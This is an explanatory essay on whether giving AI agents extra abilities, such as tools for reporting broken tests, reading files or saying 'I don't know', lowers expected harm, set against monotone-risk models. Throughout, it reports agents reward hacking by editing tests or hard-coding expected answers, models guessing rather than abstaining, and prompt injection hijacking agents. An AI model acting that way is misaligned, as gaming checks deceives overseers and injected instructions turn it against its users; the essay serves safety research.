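# Cases where giving an AI system more abilities makes it safer

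## What does it mean for an added ability to make an AI system safer?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files, search the web or send messages. Some abilities can make an agent safer, such as the ability to decline a question, report that a task is broken, ask a person or undo a step, and removing one of these may make the system more dangerous. Many other abilities fit the rule of thumb that people who secure these systems usually start from, which is that the fewer things an agent can do, the less harm it can cause.

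Suppose a coding agent must write a program and revise it until it passes a set of automatic tests, but one test wrongly rejects correct programs. If the agent can only edit files and run the tests, it can submit a correct program that fails. It could also pass by copying the expected answer into the program or changing the test. Passing in either of these ways is reward hacking, which means meeting the measured criterion of a task without doing what the task's author intended. A tool for reporting the faulty test to a human reviewer would give the agent another option.

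Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran roughly this comparison with eight models from five developers and nine programming problems whose tests had known defects. Without the reporting tool, the agents hacked 23.6% of 360 runs. With the tool they hacked 15.0%, and with the tool plus a written policy that listed forbidden tricks, 5.3%. The test files stayed unlocked throughout, so the agents hacked less often even though they had gained an ability and lost none.

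### Abilities, permissions and expected harm

An *ability* is anything a system can do, whether through a trained skill, a tool it can call or an option its setting offers. A *permission* is authority that someone outside the system grants it to use a tool, read data or change something. A system can have one without the other. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a system that can reach a social media site and read it but has no authority to post there. A system may also have authority to post but no means of reaching the site.

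*Expected harm* is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. For a system with the set of abilities A:

R(A) = Σ P(o | A) × h(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o when the system has the abilities in A, and h(o) is the harm o causes. An added ability x is a *protective ability* in a given setting if it lowers this sum while the system's other abilities stay the same, that is, if R(A ∪ {x}) < R(A).

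Gomez's figures illustrate the definition and how much the result depends on the harm assigned to each outcome. If a hacked run counts as a harm of 1 and every other run as 0, R is 0.236 without the reporting tool and 0.150 with it, so the tool is protective. But reports take up a reviewer's time, and agents given only the tool filed one in 16.4% of runs. If handling a report adds a harm of c, the tool still lowers total harm as long as 0.150 + 0.164c is less than 0.236, which means handling a report must be less than about 0.52 times as harmful as a hacked run. That seems likely here, since 153 of the 154 reports in the experiment named the actual defect. The result might be different for a team that had to sort through false reports.

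The words "in a given setting" also matter, because a pooled result does not establish that a tool makes each model safer. One of the eight models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with the tool alone (13 of 45 runs, or 28.9%) than without it (11 of 45, or 24.4%), though the difference could easily be chance.

### Three meanings of "capability"

Writers on AI use "capability" for at least three different things, and the evidence on them differs.

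One kind of added ability is general competence, which comes from larger or longer training and improves performance on nearly everything at once. Whether it makes a system safer is unclear. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older and weaker one. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three Claude models of one generation on tasks from the same benchmark and found no steady trend. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, the stronger Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and the weaker Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. A system can also appear safe because it is weak. According to *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), agents sometimes "fail safely" on harder tasks because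 they plan too poorly to complete them. Because two models differ in size, data and training all at once, comparing them is a poor way to learn what any single ability does.

"Capability" can also mean a specific skill, such as declining to answer when an answer is too likely to be wrong. The model gains this skill in training and has it in every deployment. Or it can mean a tool or option that someone supplies at deployment, like the reporting tool above, which the operator can turn on or off for each job.

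Published definitions also differ. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define capabilities as the actions an agent can take by itself with the tools and resources it has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses the word only for what a system can do under ideal conditions, and calls the opportunities its environment provides "affordances". Advice to "limit the agent's capabilities" might therefore mean using a weaker model, removing a skill or disconnecting a tool, and there is no reason to expect these to affect harm in the same way.

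To judge whether an ability makes an AI system safer, we compare the system with one added skill, tool or option to the same system without it. The best evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and keeps everything else fixed. Real experiments only approximate this. Gomez's prompt introducing the reporting tool also included advice that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests. Agents with this tool and advice had a hacking rate of 15.0%, while agents in separate runs with no tool and only a short instruction against reward hacking had a rate of 16.9%. Much of the drop to 15.0% may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than the tool. The difference between the written policy alone (9.7%) and the policy with the tool (5.3%) is better evidence for the tool, though Gomez changed some of the prompt's wording there as well.

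### The usual assumption and why people hold it

Khoo and colleagues, whose framework comes from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, put the common view in one line: "Systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier". In symbols:

if A ⊆ B, then R(A) ≤ R(B)

*Monotone risk* means that adding abilities to an AI system never lowers its risk.

There are good reasons to think that giving an AI system more abilities can make it less safe. An agent can't delete a database it has no tool to reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user but cannot act on the world itself. The agents that did delete live databases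 had tools for irreversible actions. Action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, so the concern is growing.

Attacks are another reason to assume that an AI system with fewer abilities is safer. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to meet such text than one that doesn't, and it can obey an injected order to send money only if it has a tool that sends money. Each added tool can expose the system to more attacks or let an attack do more harm. The assumption also has formal support. In the model of *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), every subset of a safe set of abilities is itself safe.

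In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, *least privilege*, requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main argument was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives much the same advice for AI systems, recommending that operators restrict affordances and permissions to what the task strictly requires.

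Least privilege is a weaker claim than monotone risk, because Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that fewer privileges are always safer. They set the minimum by what the job requires, so one can argue that a way to report a broken test is part of the job. They also wrote that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings".

A new ability makes new outcomes possible, some of them harmful, and also changes how often an agent takes the actions it could already take. The arguments that an agent with fewer abilities has fewer ways to do harm and gives attackers a smaller target support monotone risk, but they are only about the new outcomes. Monotone risk also requires that the change in how often the agent takes its old actions never reduces harm by more than the new outcomes add.

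It is mostly reasonable to assume that an ordinary program is safer with fewer abilities, since a program that is denied a file typically stops with an error. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this when they argued that access should be off by default, because a mistaken refusal is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". But an agent told to keep going until the tests pass may not stop. If it cannot report a faulty test, it still has its goal and a file editor, so it may use the editor to make the test pass.

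Experiments by Zhong and colleagues show that added abilities can make a model cheat more or less. On tasks drawn from real software repositories, a richer set of tools, including Python and a text editor, improved the models' performance on the original tasks but also increased their cheating on impossible versions. On tasks from the same source, an option to stop and flag the problem for a human cut cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Both changes added to what the agent could do, so counting its abilities would not have predicted that one would increase cheating and the other would reduce it.

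### Three ways an addition can lower harm

An added ability can replace a harmful action, supply information before an action, or catch or reverse an error afterwards.

The reporting tool works by replacement. It gives the agent something else to do with what it has found, which makes a harmful outcome less likely and a milder one more likely. The agent doesn't need any new insight into the problem. In Gomez's experiment, 152 of the 154 reports came from runs with no hacking. This is consistent with replacement but doesn't prove it, since those runs might have been honest anyway. The drop in the overall hacking rate is stronger evidence. Replacement also requires that the agent sometimes choose the new option.

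Getting more information can help an agent before it acts. An agent that asks which of two customers named Lee should get the refund, or looks up a dosage before writing it down, may take the same kind of action as before but make fewer mistakes. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework for agent design from Meta, calls for agents to be able to clarify the user's goal whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome. The gain depends on the information being right and arriving in time to change the action.

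In terms of the sum, catching or reversing an agent's mistake reduces the lasting harm it causes but doesn't make the mistake less probable. A check can stop a bad result before anyone relies on it, and an undo function can restore a deleted file. Neither helps once the harm is irreversible, such as when someone has already read an email the agent sent by mistake.

Developers already use additions of this kind alongside restrictions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, reports that some participants gave their agents only narrow, precisely defined tools, and some added a second model to check an agent's output, reasoning or use of tools. Limiting the tools follows from monotone risk, but adding a second model gives the whole system a new ability, which makes sense only if some additions reduce harm.

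### Measuring usefulness as well

A system that does nothing causes no direct harm. If we measure only harm, a system with no abilities looks safest, and breaking a system by removing an ability looks like an improvement. So any test of whether an ability makes a system safer also has to measure how much useful work the system does with and without it.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests. They could still cheat in other ways, such as by writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

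An added reporting option can fail in the same way if agents report every hard problem and solve none. Gomez checked for this with separate validators, because the faulty tests could not show which programs were correct. The agents solved 50.6% of runs with neither tool nor policy and 52.5% with both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.2, which excludes a large loss but not a small one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the most, filing a report in 53.3% of its runs with the tool and policy. Its solve rate was 53.3% with both and 55.6% with neither. Its runs with a report lasted longer than those without one, which suggests that it was not giving up early.

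## Why do some formal models say that removing an ability never hurts?

In March 2026 Cosimo Spera proved, in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, that taking an ability away from a safe AI system always leaves it safe. Gomez's agents cheated less often when they had a tool for reporting broken tests, so taking that tool away would presumably make them cheat more. The two results are compatible because Spera counts a system as safe only if it cannot reach a harmful outcome, while Gomez measured how often agents that could cheat did so.

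### A model of what a system can reach

Spera's model starts with a finite list of everything the system might come to be able to do, including harmful things such as exporting a whole customer database. Rules connect these abilities. A system that has every ability in a rule's set of conditions S also gets every ability in the rule's set of results T. If the system lacks even one ability in S, the rule has no effect.

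To find out what a system with the abilities in A can reach, begin with A, apply every rule whose conditions the set meets, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of A, or cl(A) for short. Whoever assesses the system also draws up a set F of forbidden abilities. The system is safe if its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applied the model to customer service at an invented telecoms company. The example has twelve abilities, two of which are forbidden: changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. One rule is that an agent that can read both billing and payment records can export account data in bulk.

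Suppose an agent starts with only two abilities, classifying a customer's request and looking up the customer's record. Under Spera's rules, classifying requests lets the agent read billing records, and the two abilities together let it read payment records. The export rule then applies, so the agent is unsafe even though nobody gave it an export tool. Without the customer lookup, the agent can't read payment records and so can't export records in bulk.

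### Why every subset of a safe set is safe

The proof is short. Let A be a safe set of abilities and let B be any subset of A.

1. Every ability in B is also in A.
2. Any rule that applies to B therefore applies to A, because A contains everything the rule requires. This remains true after each round of additions, so cl(B) ⊆ cl(A).
3. Since cl(A) contains nothing from F, the smaller set cl(B) contains nothing from F either. So B is safe.

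So adding abilities to an unsafe system never makes it safe. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) restates the model in Datalog, a database language that uses if-then rules to derive new facts from known ones. Each ability becomes a fact about the system, and facts only accumulate. Spera writes that safety "can only be lost, never gained, as capabilities are added".

This is monotone risk in a yes-or-no form, where R(A) is 0 for a safe set and 1 for an unsafe one.

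Combining two safe sets of abilities, however, can produce an unsafe one. Suppose there are three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where only f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because it cannot apply the rule, but a system with both gains f and is unsafe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* is named for this result, which means that checking each part of a system separately does not establish that the whole is safe.

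*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic case in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each tool passes its own permission check, but together they leak the document's contents. The paper's remedy is to attach limits to the data as well as to the tools. Each piece of data carries a record of where the agent may send it, and the agent may send anything it makes from several pieces only to destinations allowed for all of them.

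Rules with several conditions are common in practice. *Safety is Non-Compositional* reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs, from two public benchmarks, contained at least one step that needed several abilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure doesn't show how often a combination is dangerous. Still, it suggests that anyone who adds a tool to a safe agent should recheck the whole set, though under the model this isn't necessary after removing a tool.

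### The premise that does the work

Step 2 of the proof requires that an extra ability never stop a rule from applying. This holds because every rule has the form "a system with these abilities also gets those", with no "unless".

Suppose we added a rule that an agent that can delete files can do so blindly unless it can also read them, and suppose blind deletion is forbidden. The set {delete, read} would then be safe, but its subset {delete} would be unsafe. The theorem would fail at step 2, because the new rule applies to the smaller set and not to the larger one.

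Spera's model cannot express any condition that additional facts can make false, because, as Spera proved, it is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog with the same limit. One such condition is "the agent can delete files and has no way of checking them", which stops being true once the agent gets a way of checking. The model therefore leaves out protective abilities from the start, so the theorem is not evidence that they don't exist.

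In the model, a system also keeps every ability it has reached. A tool that restores deleted files would add an ability to the closure, but "delete the wrong file" would stay there too. Similarly, the agents could cheat with or without Gomez's reporting tool, so the model's result is the same in both cases, even though the agents cheated less often with the tool.

Adding probabilities to the model, which Spera leaves to future work, would not by itself change the result. If each rule works with some fixed chance, we can imagine flipping coins in advance to decide which rules will work. However the coins land, the theorem holds for the rules that are left, so an extra ability still cannot lower the chance of reaching something forbidden. An added ability can lower that chance only if it changes the probabilities themselves, for example because an agent that can read files picks the wrong one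 less often. That depends on what the agent does with its abilities, but Spera describes the framework as concerned with "structural reachability rather than optimisation objectives".

Some models are monotone for the simpler reason that they count tools. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) measure an agent's attack surface as the number of tools it can currently see that could change something, such as tools for sending email or deleting files. Removing a tool can never raise this number. In a weighted version, reading still counts as 0, a reversible change counts as 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action counts as 4.

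The method that Iyer and Babu built on this measure nevertheless depends on the agent's ability to read. In one of their examples, the agent cannot see the tool for sending email until it has read the message and the system has confirmed the recipient. The reading step makes the agent safer, but removing the reading tool would not increase the attack surface, so the count does not distinguish a protective ability from a useless one.

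### Deleting a file with and without reading it

A made-up example shows how expected harm can give a different answer. An agent has to delete an obsolete file from a shared folder. It can delete files but cannot open them, so it chooses by filename and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. If a wrong deletion causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10.

Now suppose the agent can read each file before deleting it, and stops if the file looks wrong. If reading catches 80% of the mistakes, the agent deletes the wrong file 2% of the time and the expected harm is 2. Removing the ability to read files would raise the expected harm from 2 to 10, which monotone risk rules out.

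Reading has a danger of its own, because a file may contain a prompt injection. Suppose such text hijacks the agent with probability q and the damage is again 100. The expected harm is then about 2 + 100q, which is less than 10 as long as q is below 0.08. (The exact sum is 100q + 2(1 − q), since a hijacked run doesn't also end in an ordinary mistake. That moves the limit only to about 0.082.)

More generally, let p be the chance of picking the wrong file, c the share of those mistakes that reading catches, D the cost of a wrong deletion and H the cost of a hijack. Reading lowers expected harm if, approximately,

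qH < pcD

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8. If a hijack caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, reading would help only while q was below 0.008. So the same ability can protect when only trusted colleagues can write to the folder and do harm when strangers can write to it.

The operator could also remove deletion, which gives zero harm and no work done:

| Abilities | Can it delete the wrong file? | Expected harm | Correct deletions per 100 tasks |
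|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Yes | 10 | 90 |
| Delete and read | Yes | About 2 + 100q | About 90 if q is small |
| Neither | No | 0 | 0 |

If deleting the wrong file is the only forbidden outcome, Spera's definition makes the first two agents unsafe and the third safe. This is correct, but it gives the operator no reason to prefer the second agent to the first. Iyer and Babu's count doesn't distinguish those two either, because both have one tool that can change something and reading counts as zero. The count therefore leaves out both the 8 points of harm that reading prevents and the 100q that it adds. Iyer and Babu acknowledge part of this gap. They list bad arguments to an authorised tool, which include the name of the wrong file, among the problems their method does not prevent.

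The agent may also be worth using only if it can read. Suppose each correct deletion is worth 5 and q is close to zero. Without reading, the agent averages 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 per task, so an operator who refused to add any ability would do better not to run it. With reading, it averages 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5.

### What an extra option is worth, and to whom

Decision theory has a simple result that seems to point the opposite way from Spera's. Suppose an ideal chooser has a set of options A and takes the one with the highest expected utility, U. Adding an option x gives

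max over A ∪ {x} of U ≥ max over A of U

because the chooser can still take whatever it would have taken before. So an extra option cannot lower the expected utility of an ideal chooser by its own standard. The same is true of free information, which the chooser can ignore. The result does assume that having the new option doesn't change what the old options lead to.

In the file example, an ideal agent that cared only about avoiding harm and knew q would read files when q was below 0.08 and otherwise delete by name. Its expected harm would be the smaller of 10 and 2 + 100q, so it would never exceed 10. Expected harm exceeds 10 only if the agent reads when q is above 0.08, either because it always reads or because it underestimates q. An agent that underestimates q would still expect to gain from reading, which is why the qualifier "by its own standard" is needed.

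Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, use ideal choosers to work out when a person should let an AI system decide. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how close its values are to the person's, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box unless its expected payoff is negative. Alice can reach three boxes and averages a payoff of about 0.67 per box. Bob can reach the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob decide, purely because of his wider reach.

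Giving an agent a new option can harm its user if the two want different things. Suppose the agent would take action a, and someone offers it another action, x. The agent switches only if it prefers x to a, and the harm to the user then changes from h(a) to h(x). So adding x protects the user only if the agent prefers x to a and x is also less harmful to the user.

An agent that cares only about passing the tests will ignore a reporting tool, because reporting doesn't make the tests pass. An agent that would rather report than cheat, but would rather cheat than fail, will use the tool and do less harm. Permission to edit the test files can lead an agent to do more harm if it would otherwise have handed in a failing program. To predict the effect of an added ability, we need to know how the agent ranks its options. Real language models don't follow a fixed ranking so neatly, so experiments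 have to measure how often they take the new option.

Herrmann and colleagues proved that a person can let an agent choose from every possible set of options, and never expect to lose by it, only if she would agree with its ranking of actions once she knew its beliefs and values. If she would disagree, then for some set of options the agent picks an action that she expects to be worse than another in the set. She would therefore expect to lose if the agent were first limited to the better action and then given the full set. The requirement is much weaker for particular kinds of decision, and letting a fairly misaligned agent decide can still be worthwhile.

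Economists studied this problem before AI agents existed. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) models an agent that knows more than the person it works for but has a bias. That person cannot commit to payments that depend on the agent's decisions, but she can limit which decisions it may make. If their preferences are close enough, she does best by letting the agent choose freely within a single unbroken range, such as any budget up to a ceiling. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) describes the same trade-off for AI. An agent needs freedom of action to use its greater knowledge and abilities, but that freedom causes trouble when its goals differ from the user's.

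An agent that wants to do as much harm as possible picks the most harmful option it has, so its harm is the maximum of h over A. Adding an option can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, so monotone risk holds for this agent. Spera's model fits this case well because it treats every forbidden outcome within reach as unacceptable, however unlikely the agent is to bring it about. For an ideal agent that shares its user's aims and beliefs, the inequality is reversed, and an extra option never raises expected harm. Most real agents are presumably somewhere between these two extremes, and neither inequality holds for them in general.

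### What each kind of model is good for

Security engineers have long used monotone models of attackers. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that finds the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. In one test case, the intruder takes over a web server and uses it to take over a file server. The intruder then plants an altered program in a shared folder, gains control of a workstation that runs it, and reads a confidential project plan. Like Spera's later work, the program uses Datalog rules that only add facts.

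Ou and colleagues justify this by assuming that gaining privileges never hurts an attacker's ability to launch more attacks. This is sensible because an intruder can ignore a useless privilege. The assumption also makes the analysis fast, because the program never has to withdraw a fact or try the same steps in a different order. It can analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds, while a method that followed every possible sequence of events could take exponentially long. On a real network with hundreds of users, the program found a policy violation, which the administrators then fixed.

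The assumption was about attackers, so applying it to an AI agent's abilities treats the agent as an attacker. This is reasonable if someone may hijack the agent, if nobody knows what it will try to do, or if an outcome is so bad that no route to it is acceptable. A proof that no route exists holds whatever the agent wants and however an attacker words the injected text. An estimate of q lacks this guarantee, because a figure measured on ordinary files may be far too low once an attacker chooses what the files contain.

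Such a proof can make an unsafe system look safe if a rule is missing. Ou and colleagues could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in a public database, but they had no rules for bugs that leaked or corrupted data. Iyer and Babu's guarantee has a similar condition. An agent cannot call a dangerous tool that the system has hidden from it, but the defence fails if injected text can forge the authorisation that reveals the tool.

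Expected harm is the better measure for comparing agents that can all do some damage. Most useful agents can, since an agent that can delete files can delete the wrong one. Comparing expected harm shows whether letting an agent run a check, look something up or ask a person prevents more harm than it causes. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the estimates may not hold for a new model or against a determined attacker.

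An operator can use both. If the shared folder has a backup that nobody can replace, the operator can put "destroy the backup" in F and refuse any set of abilities that would let the agent destroy it. The operator can then compare the remaining sets by expected harm and the amount of work done to decide whether the agent should read files before deleting them. If the operator later removes the reading ability, Spera's theorem guarantees that the agent still can't destroy the backup. But the theorem doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, and in the example the agent would go back to deleting the wrong file 10% of the time.

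## Does being able to say "I don't know" reduce false answers?

Being able to say "I don't know" reduces a language model's false answers if the model uses the option on questions it would have got wrong. *Abstention* means declining to answer when the system is too likely to be wrong. Like Gomez's tool for reporting a broken test, abstention replaces a harmful reply with a mildly annoying one. But many models that can abstain rarely do, and others abstain so often that they stop being useful.

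Most of these false answers are *hallucinations*, which are plausible but untrue statements. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

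p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is above 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer when p > t and otherwise abstain.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

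The same rule follows from expected harm. Suppose a wrong answer causes harm D, a missing answer causes harm c, and a correct answer causes none. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected harm of (1 − p)D, so abstaining is better when p is below 1 − c/D. If a wrong drug dosage is 100 times as harmful as having to look the dosage up, the threshold is 0.99. If a wrong answer in a pub quiz is twice as bad as no answer, the threshold is 0.5. No single threshold suits every use, which is why Kalai and colleagues want a threshold included in each test question.

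The idea of letting a system decline to answer is much older than language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections, and Geifman and El-Yaniv with studying it in deep neural networks that sort inputs into classes. A classifier with a *reject option* can pass an unclear case to someone else, as a machine that reads postcodes might with a smudged envelope. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

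All of this assumes the system has a usable estimate of p. If a model is just as confident in its false answers as in its true ones, abstaining more often will remove both in equal proportion.

### Why models guess anyway

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake or "I don't know". This is the rule above with t = 0, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average.

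On a test that counts only correct answers, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 60. A second model that gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40, getting 4 right and 36 wrong, scores 64. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, an abstention could earn partial credit but might still score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess.

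The false answers begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but a score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing instead.

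This explains why a model that can say "I don't know" might not do so. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks, since that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Having the option and using it well

Just giving a model the option to say "I don't know" seems to reduce false answers slightly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with and without "I don't know" as a fifth choice. With it, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 27.3% and its correct answers from 67.5% to 65.4%. Granite-3.3-2B's wrong answers fell from 53.2% to 48.6% and its correct answers from 46.8% to 44.8%. Both models avoided more than two wrong answers for each correct answer they lost. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never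 used the option, and its wrong answers did not fall. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

Some questions can't be answered, however much a model knows. For example, a model can't calculate a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram if the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets that include such questions and tested 20 models on them. Some questions lack a key fact, some rest on a false premise, and some ask about things that nobody knows or that have changed since the model's training. The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 billion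 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at abstaining. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers started from, which isolates the effect of the training fairly well but is a small sample. Abstention also got worse in maths and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. One of the two models, s1.1, answered more of the answerable questions correctly but also made up missing details in unanswerable ones. It often expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is rewarding only correct answers, which fits the argument about test scores.

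A later experiment gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning itself causes false answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The reasoning models tested made things up more often than most of the ordinary ones. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made things up less with a medium reasoning budget than with a low one. When asked where an invented term came from or was discovered, it gave a false answer 73% of the time with the low budget and 44% with the medium one.

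The wording of a question also affects how often models give false answers. The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set treated an invented concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. So a model may be able to recognise that a term is fake and still define it if the user assumes it is real.

Measurements inside models also suggest that they sometimes answer even when they have information indicating that they can't answer correctly. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models just before the first word of each reply. It subtracted the model's score for the most likely first word of an abstention from its score for the most likely first word of an answer. This margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't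 answer. But on average the margin still favoured answering in 27% of the unanswerable cases. Parts of the network that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small added program that read the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and it made fewer needless abstentions.

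Simpler fixes also help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that with a system prompt describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, without many more needless abstentions. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but it may be enough for an operator who only wants fewer false answers.

### Rewarding abstention in training

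If models learn to guess because of how they are scored, changing the scoring should make them stop. Jha and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above (1 + r)/2, so setting r to 0.3 puts the threshold at 0.65.

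The table shows Qwen-3-4B's results on the medical questions. The last two columns give scores under the earlier scoring rule, which deducts 1 point (t = 0.5) or 3 points (t = 0.75) for each wrong answer.

| Qwen-3-4B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | Score per 100 questions, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 35.0 | −30.0 |
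| Option only | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 38.1 | −16.5 |
| Option and training, r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 37.7 | 17.1 |

Training cut wrong answers by more than two thirds compared with the original model, but it also removed nearly 20 correct answers in every 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does in a given use. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the trained model does no better than the untrained one with the option to say "I don't know". If a mistake does three times as much harm, only the trained model is worth using.

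Granite was much more sensitive to r. It abstained on 7% of the medical questions with r = −0.25, on 78% with r = 0, and on all of them with r = 0.3. Abstaining on every question was a poor result even by the training's own standard. At r = 0 the model got 15% right and 6% wrong, so its answers earned about 0.43 each on average. That is more than the 0.3 it received for abstaining at r = 0.3, so an ideal learner would have kept answering those questions.

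On open-ended maths, Granite instead answered "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it, and with r = −0.25 it finished with no abstentions. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples in which they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the maths problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, and its correct answers fell from 50% to 35%.

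Another approach leaves the answering model alone and adds a separate check that decides whether to show its answer. Terven and colleagues compared the two with Qwen3-14B, a larger model, on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The cheapest check asked the original model whether its own answer was true and used 500 extra questions to turn its response into a realistic probability. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model that they trained on 8,000 of its earlier answers to tell right ones from wrong ones. Averaged over the two thresholds, their figures work out as follows:

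| Method, per 100 TriviaQA questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (best of four versions) | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Calibrated check by the original model | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

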